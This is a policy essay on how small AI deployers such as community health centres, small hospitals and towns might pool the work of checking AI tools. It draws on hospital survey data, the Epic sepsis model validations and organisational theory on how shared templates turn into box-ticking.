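# Can Many Small AI Deployers Share Safety Assurance Without Hollowing It Out?

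## What must a small AI deployer check, and why can few do it alone?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it from the company that built it. A clinic, school or town that uses such a product in its own work is a deployer, as distinct from the developer or vendor. The deployer needs assurance before it relies on the product and for as long as the product stays in use. Assurance means gathering and checking evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and telling others the result. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias about developing economies, lists time, money, infrastructure and specialist skills among the things this work requires. A small clinic in a rich country can run short of them too.

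Shared assurance is any arrangement in which several organisations rely on the same templates, tests, assessor or advice. It could spread the cost of checking among them, but they may adopt the paperwork faster than they carry out the checks.

### A health centre buys a note-taker

Community health centres provide primary care to underserved patients in the United States, where 1,496 organisations ran them in 2023 (Hurlbert and Flowers, *Health Information Technology and Data Needs Assessment*, 2025). Suppose one of them wants an AI note-taker, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to sign. Such tools have spread quickly, and 73% of US hospitals used them in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026). Many documentation tools fall outside the authority of the Food and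 Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, *AI Safety in Health Systems*, 2026), so the centre cannot assume that a regulator has looked at the product.

It would have to check at least the following:

- Whether the drafts are right for its own patients, including those who speak through an interpreter or bring a relative who answers for them. Local validation means testing a system on the deployer's own cases, users and workflow, before and during use.
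- Whether the vendor's claims survive a trial. In the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide*, a roundtable of rural hospital leaders sponsored by Microsoft, Gratia Pitcher of Essentia Health said that polished products often fall short in practice. Her health system pilots everything before scaling it up.
- Where the recordings go, how long the vendor keeps them, and whether it may train models on them.
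- How staff use the tool. Aaron Grigg of Grande Ronde Hospital told the same roundtable that a clinician who signs drafts without changing anything may not be reading them closely.
- Whether quality holds up after the purchase, since a software update can alter the risks without anyone at the centre touching a setting.
- How an error reaches someone who can act on it. Patients and families often spot harm first, but Joyce and colleagues note that AI tools are largely invisible to them.
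- Who can pause or withdraw the tool, and on what evidence.

To support these checks, Joyce and colleagues also recommend an inventory of every clinical AI tool in use, a named owner who knows the workflow, and a second owner who knows the technology, even where a vendor supplies it. They also recommend an oversight team that shares no members with the deployment team, if possible. This is reasonable for a hospital group, but the median health centre had 2.08 full-time-equivalent IT staff in 2023. With two people, one can hardly oversee the other's purchase independently.

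In practice, deployers choose products for more immediate reasons. In CHCANYS's *AI Webinar Series Module #3*, a training deck from New York State's association of health centres, one centre reports that it went ahead with the note-taker Abridge, citing a survey of its own clinicians and the product's native integration with the records system. Those are sensible reasons, but beyond whether doctors like the tool, they show very little about how often it leaves a drug dose out of a note.

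### Text, pooled work and skill

A deployer in this position can borrow a template, which is a ready-made policy, form, checklist or manual that each user adapts and fills in. The health centre could take the questions above from a template and save some drafting, but it would still need to find the answers.

A small deployer could join a consortium, a standing body through which members pool money, expertise or bargaining power. Members could share the work of testing, with one team running an AI note-taker against several hundred test consultations on behalf of fifty centres. Somebody would still have to check whether those consultations resemble the ones at each centre.

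A small deployer's staff could also join a community of practice, a group of people doing similar work who meet regularly to solve problems and learn from one another. The Health AI Partnership runs one such network in US health care. Members gain skills but still have to find time to use them.

Real arrangements mix the three. CHAI's *Member Spotlight Q and A with Iowa Primary Care Association* reports that the association's health centres did not know where to start with AI, and that the association lacked the capacity to follow every new rule and practice itself. It took practical resources from CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, and shared them across its network. CHAI is advertising its own materials here, so the interview is better evidence that health centres want such help than that the help works.

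All three can be hollowed out into box-ticking, where the paperwork stays complete but the checking or safe practice it describes does not happen. At the health centre, the policy might require a clinician to review every note, and the centre might confirm on an annual form that this happens, while the software's log shows most drafts entering the record unedited within seconds. Some of those drafts will have needed no edits, but the log still gives the centre a reason to investigate that it would not get from the form.

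### How many deployers do the checking

The best figures come from American hospitals, which have more staff than most small deployers and so give too favorable a picture of them. The American Hospital Association sends an IT survey to hospital chief executives and asks them to have the person who knows most about health IT complete it. One question covers predictive models, such as software that scores a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. It asks what share of these models the hospital has evaluated for accuracy and for bias "using data from your hospital or health system". The 2024 survey added evaluation or monitoring after launch. All the answers are self-reported.

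In the journal *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that they found 65% of hospitals used predictive AI models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), extends the series by a year. It reports that by 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Only 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias, though both shares had risen from the year before. About 15% of respondents did not know the answer for accuracy, and 21% for bias, which is a little worrying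 because the respondents were the people who know most about their hospital's IT.

The brief's breakdown by type of hospital appears to follow the stricter count:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
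| Market-leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Any other records vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Hospital size matters less here than belonging to a system. On accuracy checks, the gap between small and large hospitals is nine percentage points, while the gap between independent hospitals and system members is 35. Independent hospitals also missed the general improvement. Their figure fell from 44% in 2023 to 41% in 2024, while the figure for system members rose from 66% to 76%.

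A hospital system is in effect a consortium with common management, so these numbers offer some support for pooling. But the table doesn't adjust for other differences between system members and independents, such as money and software. The question also accepts data from the hospital *or* its health system, so a fifty-bed member can truthfully answer yes even if the system's analysts tested the model only on patients at a flagship hospital two hours away. Part of the gap may therefore reflect pooled testing that didn't include the small hospital's own patients.

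These figures also concern predictive models, whereas a note-taker is generative AI, which composes new text. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 survey to relate hospitals' evaluation of predictive models to their adoption of generative AI. Hospitals with robust local evaluation of their predictive models were more likely to be planning generative AI for the following year than to be using it already. Among hospitals that did not consistently carry out any of the three kinds of evaluation, 28% were using generative AI in their records system. Caution therefore seems to have slowed some of the better-equipped hospitals, while some that evaluated less went ahead.

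The share of hospitals with generative AI built into the records system then rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. After adjusting for other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found no significant difference in generative AI use between critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, and other hospitals. Their study covers who uses the tools and who built them, but not how many hospitals tested them.

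Large organisations struggle too. A survey by the Healthcare Financial Management Association found that 18% of health systems had mature AI programmes, as Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports. Three-quarters of that group took in more than $1 billion a year from patients, and only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools.

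Health centres are well below this level. Hurlbert and Flowers, working for the centres' national association, asked them in summer 2024 whether they had sufficient resources to evaluate machine learning and predictive models. Only 32% said they did, 56% said they did not, and the rest were unsure. The national picture is probably worse. Fewer than a quarter of centres responded to the questionnaire, which was long enough that the association supplied a separate form for gathering the answers. Those that responded reported a median of four full-time-equivalent staff supporting health IT, about twice the IT staffing of the median centre nationally, though the two measures may not match exactly.

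The evidence for towns is thinner. In the University of Maryland's *AI in Local Gov Survey Summary Report*, 619 local governments answered a question about which of a list of actions they had taken on their own use of AI. Of these, 9% had an organisation-wide policy or strategy, 6% had appointed a committee or task force and 4.5% had run organisation-wide training. Jordan's *How NLC’s AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (National League of Cities, 2026) reports that 96% of mayors are interested in using AI and 10% have assigned staff to it. It also reports that 38% of local government technology leaders say their organisations are unprepared to use AI safely and effectively.

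None of these figures counts tests, and whether a town has a policy doesn't tell us whether it has tried a product on its own cases. Many towns are also very small. Tech Policy Press' *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* reports that nearly 90% of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents, and that emerging guidance assumes staff and budgets they lack. No known survey like the hospital one covers small private firms, so the belief that they share the problem rests mostly on analogy.

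### Money, expertise and authority

"Lack of capacity" covers three different shortages, and the health centre survey is detailed enough to pull them apart.

Money is the most widespread challenge. Of the centres that answered, 97% called the expense of AI tools a challenge and 81% called it a major one. The cost of evaluating the tools was a challenge for 91% and a major one for 56%.

Lack of expertise comes close behind, with 90% saying they lacked the technical or staffing capacity to manage the tools. In local government, it seems to be a bigger barrier than money. ICMA, an association of local government managers, reports that 63% of municipal respondents named limited expertise or staffing as the biggest barrier to adopting or scaling AI, while 41% cited funding. A grant would not help those towns much unless it also provided someone with the needed skills.

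The third shortage is authority, meaning the power to refuse a product or demand answers about it. Of the health centres, 67% said that vendors do not provide the information they need to make decisions. In addition, 57% lacked direct access to the controls that turn on or manage AI tools in their records system, and 40% could not extract the data to evaluate a model. Fewer centres rated these as major problems than rated cost as one; 26% did so for vendor information. That may mean authority matters less than cost. It may also reflect inexperience, since 77% of centres did not yet use predictive models, and buyers tend to learn what a vendor will not disclose only when they ask.

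A small hospital that receives its records system from a larger institution can gain expertise it could never afford, but it can also lose its say over which AI tools run on its wards. Grande Ronde Hospital has such an arrangement, and Grigg said the host sometimes deploys AI tools without asking for the hospital's input. When the hospital wants a tool of its own, it may need the host's approval. Amy McDaniel of Iowa Specialty Hospital, which has a similar arrangement with the University of Iowa, praised the oversight and vendor evaluation that come with it.

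Sharing should help with money and expertise because members can split the cost and use the same experts, provided the shared work fits each member. It helps less with authority, since a common questionnaire cannot make a vendor reply, and a jointly funded test that finds a fault is of limited use to a clinic that cannot switch the tool off. Bargaining as a group might give members more authority, and so might new funding. Laura Kreofsky of Microsoft told the roundtable that federal funding for rural health has given rural organisations unusual influence with vendors. She works for a vendor, but the claim is plausible while the funding lasts.

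Many health centres would be comfortable relying on the company that sells them the software to evaluate it, which complicates shared assurance. Asked whose evaluation of a predictive model they would accept, 42% said they would be very comfortable relying on their records vendor, and 13% said the same of an independent non-profit.

### What counts as working

The organizers of a scheme for sharing assurance can easily count the templates members download and the policies they adopt, but a more demanding test is whether sharing changes what deployers find, what they do about it, or what harm occurs.

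Suppose fifty health centres adopt a common protocol for their note-takers. If it leads reviewers at several centres to discover that drafts lose information when an interpreter is in the room, the protocol has changed what the centres find. It has also changed their practice if they then stop using the tool for those visits or get the vendor to fix it. A fall in wrong doses traced to faulty notes would be the best evidence that the protocol works, but also the hardest to get, because serious errors are rare in any one clinic and staff may never connect them to the software. A rise in reported errors just after the protocol arrives could well be a good sign, since people who start looking usually find more.

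Even the hospital survey does not fully meet this standard, because it records only whether an evaluation took place. A hospital that found a fault and withdrew its model would give the same answer as one that found the same fault and kept using the model.

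## Which parts of the work can be shared?

Some of the questions a health centre has to ask about an AI note-taker have the same answer for every buyer, such as whether the vendor encrypts its recordings. Others have answers that depend on the clinic, such as how good the drafts are when a patient's daughter does half the talking.

This suggests a rule for dividing the work. If the answer would be the same wherever somebody looked for it, one team can find it for everyone. If the answer varies but the way of finding it does not, clinics can share the method and each run it on their own cases. That leaves decisions about a clinic's own staff and patients, which nobody outside can make. For the note-taker, the division looks roughly like this:

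| Task | How far clinics can share it | What each clinic still does |
|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy review of the vendor | Once for all | Checks its own settings and logins |
| Test of the model on common cases | Once for all, repeated for each new version | Judges whether the cases resemble its own |
| List of known hazards | Once for all | Works out which ones apply |
| Local validation | Common protocol, run locally | Supplies the cases and someone to mark the drafts |
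| Monitoring after launch | Common script, run locally | Reads the output and acts on it |
| Workflow and staffing | Local only | Decides who reviews drafts, and when |
| Pausing or withdrawing the tool | Local only | Names the person and the fallback |

Sharing the security review is the easiest way to save work, because a second specialist reviewing the same product for another clinic would mostly read the same documents. Dutch universities already share a privacy assessment of Microsoft's Copilot, though this doesn't settle whether the law lets a deployer rely on someone else's assessment.

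A shared model test is useful only for the task and version it covered. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 language models on reports from three Chinese hospitals. Models with downloadable weights did about as well as proprietary ones at spotting basic errors in a report. They did worse at assigning the standard category for how suspicious a lesion looks, with a mean accuracy of 41% on reports covering one type of scan, compared with 49% for proprietary models. A buyer who saw only the error-spotting results would not have known about this difference.

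A shared hazard list can include problems that one clinic might never think to look for. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter, then ran the recordings through two AI note-takers. One product carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other carried 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words got through most often, with one product carrying over eight of the ten and the other all ten. In one consultation, the patient mentioned not hearing well, the interpreter left it out, and one product's note recorded "no other hearing problems".

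The simulation was small and used software from August 2025, so the rates may not hold for current products. The hazard still belongs on a list that every clinic gets. How much it matters at each clinic depends on how many visits use an interpreter, which the clinic has to count itself.

For validation and monitoring, *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) compares local testing to the antibiogram, a hospital's own summary of which antibiotics work against the bacteria found in its patients. Hospitals can use the same method to compile antibiograms, but a doctor would be unwise to prescribe from another hospital's.

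Adapting a shared method can take a lot of work. Dias describes evaluators in India who took up a common test of bias in language models. The test covered race, religion and disability but not caste. Before running an experiment, they had to revise the questions, have people check them for relevance, translate them into seven languages, get the translations verified and devise new measures. An American clinic that borrows a note-taker protocol will probably need far fewer changes, but it should plan for some.

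The local tasks need people more than documents. At Bryan Health System, one of the cases Joyce and colleagues describe, five groups review proposed AI tools. They cover clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality and data, and each wrote its own 12-question assessment. A small clinic could copy all 60 questions, but not the five groups. Joyce and colleagues also want each deployer to plan what staff will do if a tool goes offline. Being able to switch off an AI note-taker may be of little use on a busy day if the clinic has let its transcription contract lapse and has nothing to fall back on.

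### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading vendor of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals began using the model.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test on nearly 40,000 of the university's own hospitalisations and got 0.63. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in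 five, and that a patient who triggered an alert had only a 12% chance of having sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

Much of that gap may have come from how Epic defined sepsis rather than from anything particular to Michigan. Singh gave two reasons for the gap. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and billing habits vary. It also dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients,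 but did not think its analysis was wrong.

One independent test at any competent hospital could have exposed this problem for everyone, and the Michigan results came out three years after the model was released. In that respect, the episode supports shared testing more than local testing.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that tests elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Separate teams ran these tests, and differences in their methods could explain some of that range, so it does not prove that the model's accuracy depends on the hospital.

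### One protocol at four health systems

A newer study avoids that difficulty. Epic released a rebuilt sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four large health systems, using one definition of sepsis and one analysis plan. They ran the analysis separately at each site and shared no patient data between sites, which is the "common protocol, run locally" arrangement in practice.

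| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new model beat the old one at all four hospitals. But each hospital has to choose the score that triggers the alarm, and the right score varied widely. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would set the cut-off at 14 and Emory at 37. Michigan would catch fewer cases with Emory's cut-off, Emory would get more false alarms with Michigan's, and an average of the four hospitals' cut-offs would suit neither.

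Some of the variation came from how the hospitals work. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and run one. At Michigan, 30% of the patients who developed sepsis had no reliable score before it set in, compared with 10% at Emory, and a vendor could not work out that difference from the software alone.

The study reports no separate results for small hospitals, so its implications for them are unclear. The model did better at the systems that include community or safety-net hospitals than at the two academic centres, perhaps because more patients at those systems arrived with sepsis already developing, which is easier to predict. The model might therefore do better at a small hospital than it did at Michigan. However, all four systems had tuned it on their own past patients before launch, so Wong and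 colleagues could not say how it performs untuned, which may well be how a hospital with two IT staff runs it.

### Do language models travel better?

Language models may depend less on local codes and equipment because they work from ordinary text, and there is some evidence for this. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (2026) reports that three models performed stably across six centres with different patients and note-writing styles. It suggests that such tools may not need retraining or tuning at each site.

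By contrast, *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* (2026) tested three language models on identifying reports of a procedure that opens narrowed heart arteries. Their performance varied significantly by clinical site, partly because the number of reports per site was uneven.

Sites can also differ in whether a language model is worth having. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which emergency patients would return after discharge and need admission. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, the best language-model setup reached an AUC of 0.746, against 0.723 for the best conventional model. At Vanderbilt in Tennessee, a simple statistical model reached 0.799 and the best language model 0.789, a difference that chance could explain. The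 Vanderbilt sample contained only 106 returning patients, and the two centres used different commercial models, so this is weak evidence that language models cannot help there. Still, a hospital like Vanderbilt that bought the tool because of the New York result could probably have matched it with a simple model that trains in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Liu and colleagues recommend running such a model first, and a consortium could easily write the script for it.

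The psychiatric result may well hold for tasks where the symptoms are plain from the text, and better models may reduce some of the remaining variation. But showing that a model doesn't need retraining at each site doesn't show that it needs no testing there. The researchers learned that performance was stable by testing at all six centres. For scans, *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to test AI tools on their own patients and imaging protocols, even when a product carries the CE mark required for sale in Europe.

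Even if a model performed identically everywhere, the people using it would still perform differently from site to site. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, installed the same monitoring software at two NHS trusts in a simulation with past chest X-rays. Each trust processed its own images and shared only summary figures. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the AI stayed flat at one trust and rose at the other, from about 70% to a little over 80% on the fitted trend.

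The readers at the first trust were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the work, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted it around clinical duties and on-call shifts. The rise could mean that the trainees were relying too much on the AI, or that they had learned when to trust it. The study had no record of the right answers, so it cannot show which, and no individual reader's change was large enough to rule out chance. Someone at the trust would have to investigate the cause.

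The trial also shows how a routine oversight can make shared monitoring fail. The platform kept raw data for 30 days, and nobody extracted the second trust's data in time, so two of the three kinds of monitoring there produced no results. Luis and colleagues deserve credit for reporting this openly, since some of them work for the company that makes the platform.

### What sharing saves

Suppose the work one team can do for everyone costs $200,000, and the work each clinic must do for itself costs $10,000 per clinic. A clinic on its own would have to pay $210,000, so in practice it doesn't do the work. If 100 clinics split the cost of the common work, each pays $2,000 for that and $10,000 for its own work, or $12,000 in all.

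Most of the saving comes while the group is still small. Each clinic would pay $30,000 in a group of ten and $10,200 in a group of a thousand. The bill never drops below $10,000 per clinic, because each one still has to pay for its own local work.

With 100 members, that local work accounts for $10,000 of the $12,000 each clinic pays, so a manager looking for savings will look there first. If the clinics cut it, they would still have a thorough security review and a good model test, and the file might look much as it did before. But the local work is the only part that involves a clinic's own patients, so without it nobody would have checked whether the tool works in any of the hundred clinics. The cut would save each clinic $10,000, when sharing had already saved it $198,000.

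A better way to bring down the local cost is to spend more on the shared method. Suppose the group spends another $50,000 on a script that pulls a random sample of notes and a form that makes them quick to mark, and this cuts each clinic's local cost to $6,000. Each clinic then pays $8,500 in total and still tests the tool on its own visits. It is unclear whether a real script would save that much, but a consortium could find out cheaply with a few members before paying for the rest.

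### Rare errors and local faults

Pooling also helps detect errors too rare for one clinic to notice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a note-taker makes one serious error in every 20,000 uses, and that a clinic uses it 5,000 times a year. The clinic would average one error every four years. In any given year, it would have about a 22% chance of at least one error and under a 3% chance of a second, when somebody might start to suspect a pattern. A hundred such clinics together would average 25 errors a year.

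A single clinic learns very little from a year without errors. If it sees none in 5,000 uses, it can rule out only error rates above about one in 1,700 by the usual 95% standard, and that is about twelve times the actual rate.

These figures assume that staff notice every error. If they notice and report only one in five, a clinic's chance of recording even one error in a year falls to about 5%, while the pool still gets about five reports to compare. Joyce and colleagues suggest making reporting easier with something as simple as a thumbs-down button.

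But a pool can also hide a fault. Suppose one of the hundred clinics has a bad microphone in its busiest room, and its rate of serious errors is one in 1,000 uses, twenty times the normal rate. That clinic will have about five errors in a year, and the pool will record about 30 instead of the expected 25. Chance could easily produce that difference, so anyone watching only the total would see no reason to act. Listing the same reports by clinic makes the problem obvious, because at the normal rate, the chance that any of the hundred clinics would have five errors in a year is less than one in a thousand.

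Something similar may have happened in a real study of chest X-rays. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested one product at its factory setting in four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Across all 940 patients, the product detected 77% of the visible cases of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, as in pneumonia. The figure varied from 43% to 86% between hospitals.

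The 43% appears to rest on six of just 14 cases, and the difference between hospitals was not statistically significant in the study's own test, so it may be due to chance. But if the product really is that weak there, the pooled figure would hardly show it, because leaving that hospital out raises the figure only to about 80%. The evidence on false alarms is firmer. The product wrongly flagged consolidation in 8% of the patients without it at one hospital and 27% at another, and differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

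A pool therefore needs to report results for each member as well as the total. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that does both. According to Joyce and colleagues, it automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organisations, sends each one its own results, and can spot broader trends sooner than any single member could. A very small clinic would still have too few cases for its own results to mean much, and might do better to compare itself with a group of similar clinics.

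### When everyone relies on the same test

Sharing a test also means sharing its mistakes. Suppose a product has a defect that affects all 100 clinics using it, and a competent test has a 10% chance of missing it. If the clinics rely on one shared test, there is a 10% chance that they all miss the defect. If each runs its own independent test, about ten will miss it, but the chance that all 100 do is practically zero.

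On average, the same number of clinics miss the defect in both cases, but with separate tests at least one clinic almost certainly finds it and can warn the others. This helps only if clinics have a way to share warnings and those that find the defect use it. Otherwise, about ten clinics keep using a product that the other ninety know is faulty.

Real tests are also less independent than this. Clinics that download the same protocol will tend to overlook the same things, and even different methods can fail on the same cases. Liu and colleagues compared a language model with a conventional model on 231 emergency patients who returned and needed admission. The language model missed 67 of them and the conventional model missed 59. If their misses had been unrelated, both models would have missed about 17 of the same patients, but they both missed 29. The comparison is loose because the models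 were making predictions about patients, not testing a product. Still, the conventional model caught 38 of the 67 patients that the language model missed. This suggests that a second check is useful, but less useful than multiplying the miss rates implies.

An obvious reply is that most of the hundred independent tests would never happen, because without shared testing most small deployers would run no test at all. Hospital surveys support this. Everson and colleagues found that, among hospitals using predictive models, 33% did not consistently check accuracy, check for bias or monitor after launch. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who made a model is unlikely to have tested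 it thoroughly, and small clinics have fewer staff than hospitals.

The reply is largely right. Suppose that without a shared test, 41 of the 100 clinics would test the product themselves, matching the 2024 rate of accuracy checks at independent hospitals. If each test has the same 10% chance of missing the defect, about 37 clinics would find it. A shared test would have a 90% chance of revealing the defect to all 100 clinics, so an average of 90 would learn of it. The shared test therefore protects far more patients, unless clinics that run their own tests can be relied on to warn those that don't.

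A consortium can also afford to hire more than one test team. In the cost example, if the whole $200,000 went on testing, three separate teams would cost $600,000, or $6,000 per clinic, and raise each member's bill from $12,000 to $16,000. If the teams were independent, the chance of all three missing the defect would fall from 10% to 0.1%. In practice it would fall by less, so the group should pick teams that use different test cases and methods, and should not let them see each other's results until they have all finished.

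A shared test cannot find a fault that exists in only one clinic, such as the bad microphone, however many teams repeat it. Some clinics that would have run no tests will be better off with the shared test alone. But another clinic might have spent two weeks trying the note-taker on its own patients. If it skips that trial because it already has the consortium's report, it may be more likely to miss a fault of its own than it was before it joined.

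## How does a template turn into box-ticking?

A template can turn into box-ticking without anyone lying. A clinic that skips its own trial of an AI note-taker can still have a complete file, because someone can fill in the template's local validation section by writing, truthfully, that the clinic read the consortium's test report and found it satisfactory. Sociologists described how this happens in schools and hospitals decades before either began buying AI.

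### Why paper and practice drift apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (the departments, programmes and rules it has on paper) from what its staff do day to day. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structure because governments, professions and the public expect it, whereas the usual view was that they adopt it to coordinate work efficiently. Having the expected structure makes an organisation look legitimate and responsible, which helps it win resources and fend off claims of negligence, whether or not the structure affects the work.

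Organisations are expected to follow general rules that don't always fit their particular work. A hospital that enforced every general rule to the letter would obstruct its own staff, and one that measured how far practice departs from the rules would be documenting its own failings. Organisations therefore separate their formal rules from their actual work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Instead of inspecting the work, they rely on what Meyer and Rowan called a "logic of confidence", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job.

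According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies also tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because inspecting is disruptive and can undermine confidence in the whole arrangement. A consortium that collects its members' AI policies could easily do the same, since it needs their goodwill and gains little by embarrassing them.

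Meyer and Rowan's theory has limits. They offered propositions and examples but no measurements, and they expected decoupling mostly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, and less in industries like car manufacturing, where customers can inspect the product. An AI note-taker falls in between. Anyone with the recording can check whether a draft left out a drug dose, but checking takes time, so a clinic can know how good its notes are only if someone pays for that time.

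Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that what people demand of audits fits poorly with what audits can do, and that an audit imposes its own values on an organisation, sometimes with damaging side effects. At a health centre with two IT staff, time spent writing up a test for the auditor leaves less time for testing. But Power's later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), holds that auditing does not inherently undermine what an organisation values and may add to it.

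Regulation is one reason organisations want templates. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classified rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A regulator can prescribe equipment or procedures, set results that the firm must reach, or make the firm plan its own controls, an approach they called management-based regulation. Under this last approach, a firm typically has to identify its hazards, decide how to reduce them, monitor whether the controls work, train its staff and revise the plan. Food safety is one of their cases, and small food businesses often meet such rules with a ready-made plan.

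Coglianese and Lazer concluded that this approach can work well when firms differ a lot from one another and regulators find results hard to monitor. Both conditions seem to hold for organisations that use AI. But part of the argument for letting firms plan is that they know more about their own risks than the government does, and this is only partly true of a small deployer. The health centre knows its patients and staffing better than anyone, but it knows much less about the product than the vendor does, and the vendor may not share what it knows.

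The two theories are also in tension, because planning rules appeal to regulators when results are hard to monitor, which is also when Meyer and Rowan would expect practice to differ from plans. A regulator that turns to plans because it cannot see results will have trouble telling a working plan from an empty one. Coglianese and Lazer recognised some of this difficulty, noting that it is often unclear what counts as good management and that regulators need to step in at several stages of a firm's work.

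### Five steps to an empty form

These theories suggest how a series of ordinary decisions can turn a template into box-ticking. Suppose a consortium sends a model policy for AI note-takers to 100 health centres, and an office manager at one centre has until Friday to return it.

The policy comes with sample text, including a statement that a clinician reviews every draft before signing. The statement sounds right and the manager has no time to watch the doctors work, so the manager leaves it in, and the centre copies the form without adapting it.

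Further down, the template has a question about how often drafts go wrong when an interpreter is in the room. The manager cannot answer it, and neither can the IT staff, who cannot export the notes from the records system in bulk. The manager could probably avoid an email from the consortium by writing "low, according to the vendor" instead of leaving the box blank.

One member of the consortium's staff has to read all 100 forms, which takes five hours at three minutes each. Three minutes is enough to see that every box is filled in, but checking whether a single answer is true could take a phone call and a sample of notes. The reader therefore checks that the form is complete and assumes good faith about the rest, much as Meyer and Rowan described.

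One centre admits on its form that its doctors rarely read the drafts. If the consortium does nothing, the centre learns that its answer doesn't matter, and if the consortium only sends a longer form, the centre learns to answer differently. Either way, its next form will probably look more like the other centres' forms.

Finally, the consortium tells its funder that 98 of 100 members have completed the policy. That number is easy to collect and pleasant to report, so it becomes the target. The consortium then has a reason not to add hard questions, because members who can't answer them would lower the number.

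Each step leaves a sign that someone could look for, though most of the signs also have innocent explanations:

| Step | Observable sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff copy the form without adapting it | Sample wording survives in answers that ought to differ between sites | The sites really are alike |
| The person filling it in lacks the knowledge | Answers have no number, date or name, and the signatory cannot say where they came from | The details are in another document |
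| The reader checks presence, not truth | No form ever comes back with a question | Members fill the forms in well |
| Nothing follows from a bad answer | No setting changed, vendor contacted or tool paused after a bad answer | Staff fixed the problem informally |
| Completion becomes the goal | Reported completion is near 100%, while logs or observers find much less | The logs miss work done elsewhere |

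Near-identical text is probably the easiest of these signs to search for, and it raises suspicion in security reports too. But it is fairly weak evidence on its own, because some answers, such as those about the vendor's encryption, should be identical everywhere. It is stronger evidence when it appears in answers that should differ between deployers, such as how many visits involve an interpreter.

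A consortium can easily test whether its reviewers check that answers make sense. It can slip in a form with an absurd answer, such as a clinic reporting more interpreted visits than total visits, and see whether the form passes.

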